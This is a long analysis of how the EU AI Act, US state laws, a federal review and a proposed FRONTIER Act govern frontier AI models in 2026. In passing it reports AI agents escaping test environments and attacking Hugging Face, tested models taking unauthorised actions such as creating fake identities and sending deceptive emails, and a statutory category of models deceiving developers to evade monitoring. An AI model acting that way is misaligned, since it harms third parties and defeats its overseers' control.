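The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the EU market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fable 5 and K3 came out in 2026, so their providers get no extra time. DeepSeek has until the 2027 deadline for the model that made it famous in January 2025, if that model was on the EU market by the cut-off date.

The treatment of updates to older models is less clear. The Commission's guidelines treat later versions from the same developer as part of one model's life cycle, so a company might claim the extra year for a recent version. For high-risk AI systems, a separate category in the Act, the amended law ends the grace period when the design changes significantly. The provision on general-purpose models has no such rule. A developer would be unwise to rely on this gap for a plainly new model.

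The Omnibus postponed many duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the provider duties in Articles 53 and 55, the 2027 deadline, or the fines for model providers. It did remove the Commission's power to formally approve the Code through an implementing act, a type of binding EU measure.

### The Commission's powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers of general-purpose models. It usually begins by requesting documents and information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes these requests as legally binding. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline, and warn that the provider can be fined for false or incomplete answers.

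If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require the provider to give access, including to source code. Open weights make evaluation easier because the Commission could download K3 and test it without Moonshot's cooperation, if it had the hardware. It can examine Fable 5 closely only if Anthropic gives it access. The Commission is building its own secure environments for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

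The Commission can then ask the provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The European Commission's *Article 93* says it "may request" these measures, although news reports often describe this as a power to order a recall. A provider that fails to comply can be fined. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may hold talks with the provider, and if the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding.

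The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, the products built on models, when the same company develops both the system and the model. The Office can inspect premises in the EU and impose daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of average daily turnover. These powers cover an app such as Anthropic's chatbot, but the Omnibus did not extend them to the duties on the underlying model. The AI Office could therefore inspect Anthropic's EU offices to investigate how the chatbot labels its output, but it would have to use its older powers to investigate whether Anthropic properly assessed Fable 5's hacking capabilities.

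### How large a fine can be

The maximum fine for a model provider is 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3 per cent figure is higher for providers with a turnover above €500 million. The table shows the maximum fine for three hypothetical companies.

| Worldwide annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
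| €40 million | €1.2 million | €15 million | 37.5% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €40 billion | €1.2 billion | €1.2 billion | 3% |

The Commission must keep each fine proportionate, so the smallest company would be unlikely to lose more than a third of its turnover. But the Act sets no lower cap for small model providers. For most other breaches, the Act caps small companies' fines at the lower of the two figures. The Omnibus extended that cap to slightly larger firms but did not change the separate article on model providers.

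Turnover is also a poor measure of what a developer can afford. A developer that has raised €2 billion but sells only €100 million a year faces a maximum fine of €15 million, less than 1 per cent of the money it raised. It might treat this as a cost of releasing early and could worry more about losing access to European customers.

### What a recall could do

Anthropic could recall Fable 5 almost completely. It could cut off European customers and ask its cloud partners to do the same, and it has already suspended the model once. The weights would stay on the servers, but those customers could no longer use the model.

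Moonshot could stop offering K3 through its own service in Europe and take down its official download. It might also pressure large commercial hosts, because they need a separate agreement with it. It could not delete copies on other people's machines or stop those people from sharing the files. The Commission would address its request to the provider, and Article 93 gives it no equivalent power over a company that only runs an unmodified copy.

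Recalling K3 would still have some effect. European companies that care about legal risk would probably stop using it, and newcomers would have more trouble finding a trustworthy copy of the 1.56-terabyte model. Most users depend on a host, so some would lose convenient access. A recall would least affect people who already had the weights and meant to misuse them, so it would be a weak remedy for the risks most likely to prompt it. The Commission would achieve far more by asking a developer to delay publishing the weights.

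### Providers outside the EU

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act applies to providers that place models on the EU market, wherever they are based. A developer can do this by selling access through an API or by offering a download, even a free one if it is part of its business. Building the model into its own app also counts if the app is available in the EU, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024). Moonshot would therefore struggle to argue that K3 is outside the law if Europeans can use its service or download the weights with its permission.

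A developer could try to avoid the duties by excluding the EU from its model's market. If it does so clearly, the Commission's guidelines instead treat a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market as the model's provider. The Commission then has someone in Europe to hold responsible, but that company may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model.

Providers from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative in the EU before they put a model on the market there. The representative keeps a copy of the technical documentation and answers the authorities' questions. If it believes the provider is breaking the rules, it must end the arrangement and tell the AI Office. Without the open-source exemption, Moonshot needs a representative for K3. It is unclear whether Moonshot or DeepSeek has one. A representative would give the Commission a contact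 in the EU, but any fines would fall on the provider itself.

If a company in Beijing ignored the Commission's questions, the Commission could fine it and collect from any money or property it had in the EU. A Chinese court would be unlikely to help collect the rest. The Commission could also ask the company to withdraw the model, and AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that Brussels can cut off access to the EU market. Blocking access would probably require help from companies in Europe, such as app stores and hosts.

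Germany tried this approach with DeepSeek in 2025, under data-protection law. In May, the data-protection commissioner Meike Kamp asked the company to meet EU rules on sending personal data abroad or withdraw its app. DeepSeek did neither, so she asked Apple and Google to remove the app from their German stores, according to Mediafax's *O aplicație de inteligență artificială riscă să fie eliminată*. Italy had already blocked the app. Such measures can deprive a foreign company of customers, but removing an app does not affect weights that people have downloaded or that another company hosts.

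The EU has the most influence over companies that want to keep selling in Europe. Anthropic has signed the Code and has European business customers it could lose. The EU's influence over Moonshot depends on how much Moonshot values European sales, and many of K3's European users may never pay Moonshot because it gives away the weights.

### Enforcement from August to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, less than a month after its powers began. One set concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. According to Mondaq, the other concerned copyright and went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) instead reports that more than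 30 companies received requests across both subjects. Either way, the figure does not show how many companies had to answer questions about safety.

The Commission did not name the recipients at first. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* later identified OpenAI and Anthropic. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), but their names remain unknown. The requests suggest that the Commission intends to apply the Act to Chinese developers, but they do not mean that it has found a breach.

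Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had answered and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about the escapes from test environments, asking how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said formal investigations were also possible.

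That appears to be the latest formal step against a model provider. The Commission has announced no fine, evaluation or recall request under these powers. A slow start is understandable because the office is new to the work and was adding 38 staff in the summer. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an organisation that campaigned for early enforcement, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. The Commission also faces political pressure. Most leading hosted models come from American companies, and President Trump threatened the EU with "a very big price" after it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law.

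The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that on 2 December the Commission sent requests to Apple, Google and Meta about apps that create non-consensual nude images. It did so under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and did not target the companies as providers of general-purpose models. The AI Act's ban on such systems took effect the same day, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of turnover.

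## Holding developers to duties under US state laws

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, so the binding duties in the US come from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require large developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and then follow it. None requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

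Anthropic almost certainly has enough revenue to count as a large developer. Fable 5's training compute isn't public, but it is probably above the laws' threshold, while K3's is probably below it. A larger successor to K3 could exceed the threshold, so it still matters how these laws treat open weights and foreign companies.

### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* places some duties on every frontier developer and heavier ones on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must write, implement and publish a safety framework, which the state calls a "frontier AI framework". The framework sets out which standards the developer follows, how it decides that a risk has become serious, which safeguards it then applies and how it protects unreleased weights. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes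 a material change, it must publish the new version and explain the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The framework has to address catastrophic risk, which the statute, as enacted, defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers three situations: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user.

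Every frontier developer must also publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model, describing the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators took part. It can redact trade secrets and details whose disclosure would weaken security, so the public may see much less than the company knows. Large developers also send summaries to the state about the risks from using their models internally.

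Reports of critical safety incidents go to the California Office of Emergency Services. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The statute lists four kinds of incident:

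- someone gains access to the weights, alters them or steals them without authority, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

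These definitions leave out some serious events. If a thief copied a model's weights and no one was hurt, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first category, even though the thief could use the weights later.

SB 53 also protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing these risks. It bars developers from punishing them for disclosing a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Outsiders can read a framework but usually cannot see whether staff follow it, so the state may rely on employees to report breaches. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general and, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, can ask for a court order and recover legal fees.

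### How large the penalties are

Under SB 53, California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it does not publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish model reports and report incidents, but the law sets no fine for them. A well-funded laboratory with no sales could therefore ignore both duties without risking a penalty under this law.

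**Hypothetical example.** A developer has annual revenue of $40 billion and commits one violation in California:

$1 million ÷ $40 billion = 0.0025 per cent of revenue

The company takes in $1 million, California's maximum penalty for one violation, in about 13 minutes. The EU AI Act's maximum fine for a company with the same turnover is $1.2 billion. To reach that figure, California would have to prove 1,200 separate violations and obtain the maximum penalty for each. For a developer just above the $500 million revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue.

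The size of the fine therefore depends heavily on how a court counts violations. The statute does not specify whether a framework that goes unpublished for a month is one violation or thirty. Even if a court counted thirty, the fine would be $30 million, which the company in the example earns in less than seven hours. The prospect of a public lawsuit probably deters a company of this size more than the fine does.

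### What the other states add

New York's RAISE Act originally differed much more from California's law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The final version, which she signed in March 2026, does not include that prohibition. Its requirements for frameworks and model reports are identical to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

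The main difference is that New York has created an office within its Department of Financial Services to supervise developers. The office can write rules, so New York could add detail to the duties without passing another law. The office shares enforcement with the attorney general, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) identifies its main addition as a yearly audit by an independent third party. Large developers must arrange these audits from 1 January 2028, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later. The law sets requirements for the auditor's competence, the auditor's conflicts of interest and the report's publication, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).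 It also requires large developers to give monthly updates to employees who report concerns and to send a quarterly summary to the company's directors.

The table compares the three laws. The New York penalties come from AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, and the Illinois deadlines and penalties come from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft, so a developer should check these details against the statutes.

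| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Incident report | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
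| Enforcer | Attorney general | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | Attorney general |

A developer that operates in all three states will probably work to the shortest deadline. Both newer laws also allow federal rules to replace some state requirements. New York's office can accept federal rules on incident reporting in place of its own. Illinois can accept federal requirements for incident reports, risk reduction and audits if they are at least substantially equivalent, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

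Connecticut's SB 5 is a broad online safety law whose provisions on frontier developers concern whistleblowers. Developers may not punish an employee who works on catastrophic risks and reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. They must also tell employees about their rights (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Large developers must set up an internal reporting process by 1 January 2027, according to LexBlog.

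California has begun to organise outside checks. State senator Scott Wiener included third-party audits in SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wiener's later bill, SB 53, left them out. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), Wiener predicted that audits could return under the next governor. Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September, but neither requires developers to have an audit.

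The first, SB 813, creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations, which will assess AI models and systems under the direction of the state's Government Operations Agency. It takes effect on 1 January, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The second, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, CIO Dive reports. These bills could help Illinois indirectly, because large developers will soon need auditors and few firms have experience with this work. An auditor on California's registry would still have to meet Illinois' requirements.

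A similar bill in Utah, HB 286, would have required large developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February, the White House told Utah legislators that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill later died in the state Senate. White House opposition may not have been the only reason, but it probably had more influence in Utah, where the president's party controls the legislature, than in Illinois or Connecticut. The states that did pass laws could still lose some of their powers if Congress overrides them.

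### What the laws leave to the developer

These laws require a developer to disclose certain information and keep to its own plan. The plan must cover certain subjects, but the laws do not set the level of risk at which a company must stop. If a developer's plan allows it to release a model with advanced hacking skills once it has put "appropriate safeguards" in place, the attorney general could ask whether the company applied any safeguards, but would struggle to prove that they were not appropriate. A promise to block 99 per cent of harmful requests in a named test would be much easier to enforce.

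The laws therefore give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A developer can also replace a strict commitment with a looser one if it publishes the change and its reasons. Illinois' audits will not solve this problem, because the auditor checks compliance with the framework requirements. A company could pass the audit by carefully following a weak framework.

There is still a good case for this approach. No state agency has much experience judging whether a frontier model is safe, and a rigid standard could soon be out of date. Published frameworks let outsiders compare companies and notice when one weakens its commitments. They also let courts enforce promises that a company could once have dropped quietly. But this only works if outsiders can find out what happened inside the company, so the whistleblower protections and the Illinois audits may prove more important than the fines.

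In a serious case, California's options are also narrower than the European Commission's. SB 53 does not let the state seek a model's restriction or withdrawal, so an official who read an alarming model report on the day of release could not use that law to stop the release.

### Open weights, modified copies and foreign developers

None of the three main laws appears to exempt open-weight models. California's SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which clearly includes publishing weights. New York's final text adopts some of California's key definitions, and Illinois' law takes the same approach, so publishing weights probably counts as deployment in those states too, although a developer should check the wording in each.

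The timing of the model report suits open-weight developers less well. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) explains that the report is due before a new model becomes available to third parties. A developer that followed Moonshot's schedule for K3 would therefore have to report by the time it launched the hosted service, eleven days before it published the weights. SB 53 would probably not require a second report for the release of the weights, so a careful developer would cover both forms of release in the first.

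Modified copies mostly fall outside these laws. California adds the computing used for fine-tuning to that used in the original training, so a slightly altered copy of a frontier model is still above the threshold. But a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing to pass the threshold themselves. Suppose a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publishes the weights, and another company uses 10^21 FLOP to train away its refusals. The second company has used only 1/200,000 of the original computing and has no duties under SB 53. Start-ups that fine-tune existing models also have no duties under New York's law, according to AlgeriaTech.

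The original developer does not have to report on the altered copy either, because its duties cover the models it releases itself. But if the developer found out that the copy had contributed to a catastrophe, it would probably have to report the incident. It could also be liable if it had claimed in its model report that the safeguards would survive fine-tuning, knowing they would not. Otherwise, the state would have to use older laws, such as criminal laws against hacking, to act against whoever altered or used the model.

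SB 53's definition of a frontier developer doesn't depend on where the company is based. But a state court can usually hear a case against an outside company only if the company has deliberately done business in the state and the claim relates to that business. Selling API access to Californian customers would probably be enough. Posting free weights on a website that anyone can visit is a weaker connection, and a developer that did nothing else in California could reasonably argue that the state's courts have no authority over it.

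Even if California won, it would have the same difficulty as the European Commission in collecting money from a developer in Beijing. Whistleblower protection would also do little for the developer's staff in China.

### The compliance record in 2026

Anthropic published its framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. Developers post these frameworks on their own websites and the law does not create a public register, so anyone checking compliance across the industry has to look at each company's site.

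The first public allegation that a developer had breached California's SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI disputed the claim. The attorney general does not appear to have taken any public action over it, and the group could not seek the law's penalties itself.

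A much more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena in September. His office said in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) that it was also monitoring the wider industry's compliance with California law. A coalition of 15 states also demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

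California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that the company tested models without proper oversight despite knowing they were dangerous, and misled the public about its precautions. He also claims that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that Bonta accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by sending little more than public information and redacted messages.

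OpenAI responded that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a spokesperson pointed to the technical reports OpenAI has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The court has not yet ruled on the allegations.

The front page of the complaint cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisance, but not SB 53. SB 53 may still play a part, because the Unfair Competition Law allows the state to sue over breaches of other statutes. Bonta's claim that OpenAI broke its own internal policies is also close to what SB 53 prohibits. But the older laws have advantages for him, because he has asked the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, and SB 53 provides for neither.

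The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is $2,500 per violation, according to Bonk (2026) in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, so 400 violations would equal one maximum penalty under SB 53. But California courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people affected, which could make the total very large for a company with millions of customers.

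It is also uncertain whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. No one is known to have died or been injured, so the attack would not count as a loss-of-control incident. It could fall under the category for deceptive models, but the state would have to show that the deception materially increased the risk of a catastrophe. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days after the attack began. A shorter deadline like New York's would not have helped during those days, because OpenAI did not yet know about the attack.

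In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen its law by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for attempts to break through other companies' security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The proposal would address the weakness that the attack exposed, but it would also require OpenAI's competitors to take a precaution that OpenAI now has strong reason to take anyway.

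No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by December 2026. In February, when the law had been in force for a month, Wiener thought it was too soon to judge it. After eleven months, California has brought its largest case against a frontier developer mainly under laws it could have used without SB 53.

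## Testing before release: the US federal review and the bills in Congress

The state laws let officials read a developer's own account of its tests, usually on the day a model is released. The federal government can test some models itself before release, but only if the developer agrees. Several bills in Congress would make outside checks compulsory, and some would let the government stop a model that posed an extreme and immediate danger.

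### How the federal review works

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. It called for a voluntary review of models with advanced hacking skills and gave agencies until 1 August to settle the details. Officials presented the resulting framework at the White House on 4 August to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to it. Fable 5 and K3 were already out by then, so neither could have gone through this process before release.

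The review begins when a developer asks the government whether its model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency CISA and defence officials, according to Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) notes that the final decision lies with an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

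If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. These might be companies that run critical infrastructure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The public may have to wait longer. An unsigned draft of the order had allowed 90 days for the review, according to the IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

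Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, Axios reports. The government then tests nearly the same model that customers will get. But by then the developer has finished most of the training and probably planned the launch, so fixing a serious problem is harder than it would have been a few months earlier.

During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Axios also reports that "employees would be limited from accessing models", without specifying whose employees. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's staff. If she is right, the review would restrict a company's internal use of an unreleased model for up to a month. If the phrase refers to government employees, the limit is an ordinary security precaution.

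The order gives the government no power to block a release after a bad test result. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. Officials can presumably tell the developer what they found and ask for stronger safeguards, but the developer can still release the model.

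Ignoring a warning would still be risky. In June, the administration had already used a separate export directive to make Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) calls the review voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate could face export controls or another intervention. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, told Nolan that the review amounts to a "de facto licensing regime". A formal licensing system might treat developers better, since it would normally have published criteria and a right of appeal.

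The tests and the threshold are classified. The White House does not plan to publish the framework either, and it has not named the trusted partners. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy cite national security and the fact that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute replied that there may be good reasons to classify the tests, but none to hide how the programme works. His distinction is sensible because developers could train their models to pass a published test, while publishing the procedure would mostly help companies prepare.

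### Testing by CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute

The government also tests models under arrangements separate from the order. Before the order, NIST, which includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These agreements gave NIST access to major new models before and after release, so they were broader than a single 30-day review of cyber capabilities. But the Congressional Research Service points out that they did not cover every frontier developer or require anyone to publish the results. It is unclear how far they still operate alongside the new review.

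The UK's AI Security Institute also needs developers' cooperation to test unreleased models, and it cannot forbid a release. Unlike the American reviewers, it has published some alarming results. In July, it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access for cybersecurity tests and switched off key safeguards. Nolan reports that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, such as creating fake identities on the software site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. A government can cause harm by testing a dangerous model, which is a good reason for strict handling rules.

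CAISI and the UK institute have also assessed K3 together. A government can test published weights without the developer's agreement, but by then it is too late to get the developer to fix the model before release.

### The exclusion of open-weight models

On 4 August, Axios reported that the framework leaves out open models and that nothing in it restricts them after release. The next day, Mitchell reported that officials were considering adding open-weight models later. It is unclear whether they have. The framework is unpublished, so officials could change it without announcing the change. A developer planning to publish weights should therefore ask the government whether the framework covers its model.

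A voluntary review was unlikely to cover Moonshot. American companies take part to stay on good terms with their government, and a source quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* said that "China doesn't care about that". Supporters of the exclusion also worry that some customers might switch to Chinese models if American developers had to wait a month for a review while Chinese developers published freely. MacCarthy says that the chip maker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association campaigned to protect open models.

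The lack of leverage over China explains why the review can't examine K3, but not why it leaves out American developers. Meta attended the White House meeting and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. An earlier version, available only as a hosted service, had broken into another company's systems during a test. MacCarthy argues that Meta's plan to release the newer version's weights is no reason to exempt it from testing.

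Anyone can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, which is a reason to test the model without them and find out what malicious users could do with it. The review is about hacking skills, which remain in the weights after the safeguards are removed. Another argument for the exclusion, that testing these safeguards is pointless, is therefore not a reason to skip the review.

The strongest objection to the framework is that it excludes open-weight models, whose developers can act on test results only before publication. A voluntary review could give a careful developer a reason to delay, though it would not stop one determined to publish.

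The effect on competition is also uncertain. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the exclusion could help Chinese open-source companies. Some smaller American developers fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. MacCarthy would address the lack of leverage by making safety testing a condition of access to the American market for all models, foreign and domestic. This requirement would go much further than a voluntary review and would probably need a new law.

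### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that it is legally unenforceable.

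A signatory that broke the accord would therefore face no fine or court order under it, and Moonshot did not sign it. The signatory might lose goodwill at the White House, which matters to companies that depend on federal contracts and export decisions. It could also face a lawsuit under other laws if it had misled customers by advertising its compliance, much as California accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its precautions.

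### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would create binding duties and put the Department of Commerce in charge of them. A new Under Secretary for AI Security would write the detailed rules. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it.

The table lists the main duties in the July text, as posted by the US House of Representatives. Each tier also has the duties of the tiers listed above it.

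| Developer | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish a report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework; have an independent audit every year; register with Commerce |
| Very large | Hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures at least every six months |

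The yearly audit, like the one in Illinois, checks only whether the developer has followed its own framework. The bill requires the licensed organisation to judge whether the developer's safety measures are adequate to ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The state laws set no standard for judging whether safety measures are adequate.

**Hypothetical example.** A model is expected to produce $50 billion in benefits and has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster:

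0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion expected loss

The benefits are five times the expected loss, so an assessor who compared only these two figures could approve the safety measures, but one who gave more weight to extreme losses might reject them. The bill prescribes neither method but requires each organisation to propose its own, and the Under Secretary must find the plan adequate before granting a licence.

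The developer picks and pays the organisation that assesses it, which could encourage leniency. To counter this, the bill says an organisation's licence can be revoked if a model it has verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. But the bill also shields these organisations from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of death or serious injury where the plaintiff can prove wilful misconduct. This protection may attract firms to a new and risky business, but it makes the threat of losing a licence much more important.

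The earlier Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June, would have required licensed assessments for all large developers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act requires these assessments only for very large developers.

None of these checks is a condition of release. A developer could launch a model between two assessments as long as it published the required report. If the organisation later found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

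### Incident reports and penalties

The bill defines a reportable incident more broadly than California's SB 53 does. Theft of a frontier model's weights and loss of control of a model both count, even if no one is hurt. OpenAI would therefore probably have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The 72 hours start when the developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours.

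The maximum penalty for breaking the reporting or audit rules is $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, whereas SB 53 leaves that question open. A developer with $40 billion in annual revenue that failed to publish its framework for a year could owe $365 million, or about 0.9 per cent of that revenue. State attorneys general who opt in would receive incident reports and could sue for these penalties.

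### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The initial order would be provisional and last up to 45 days. The Secretary would normally have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this step if the danger were too urgent.

The developer could ask for a hearing at the department, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could not challenge the provisional order in court until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, so a model could be unavailable for 135 days before the Secretary needed a new finding to renew the order. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful breach could bring up to ten years in prison.

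The bill would make this the only way for a federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Developers would accept a government power to stop them in exchange for a clear procedure. But the clause might not prevent officials from restricting a model on other grounds.

### How the FRONTIER Act treats open weights

The FRONTIER Act does not exempt open-weight models. It treats the release of weights as a substantial modification if the release calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer that first hosted a model and published the weights eleven days later, as Moonshot did with K3, might therefore have to publish two reports. California's SB 53 probably requires only the first report.

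The emergency power could be especially useful before a developer publishes a model's weights. An order can apply to particular ways of providing access, so the Secretary could block publication of the weights while letting the developer continue its hosted service.

The order would be much less useful afterwards. It would apply to modified versions of the model by default, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly worked with them. It probably wouldn't bind someone who had downloaded the weights and altered them independently.

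K3 is probably below the bill's compute threshold. If Moonshot trained a successor above that threshold, the bill could apply, since it covers companies operating in foreign as well as interstate commerce. The United States would then face the same problem as the EU in enforcing penalties against a company in Beijing.

### The dispute over state laws

Section 9 of the July text would preempt, or override, some state laws. It would bar states from placing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Trahan's office says the section targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. States could still enforce general laws, protect children and regulate businesses that use AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on general laws, so it would probably survive.

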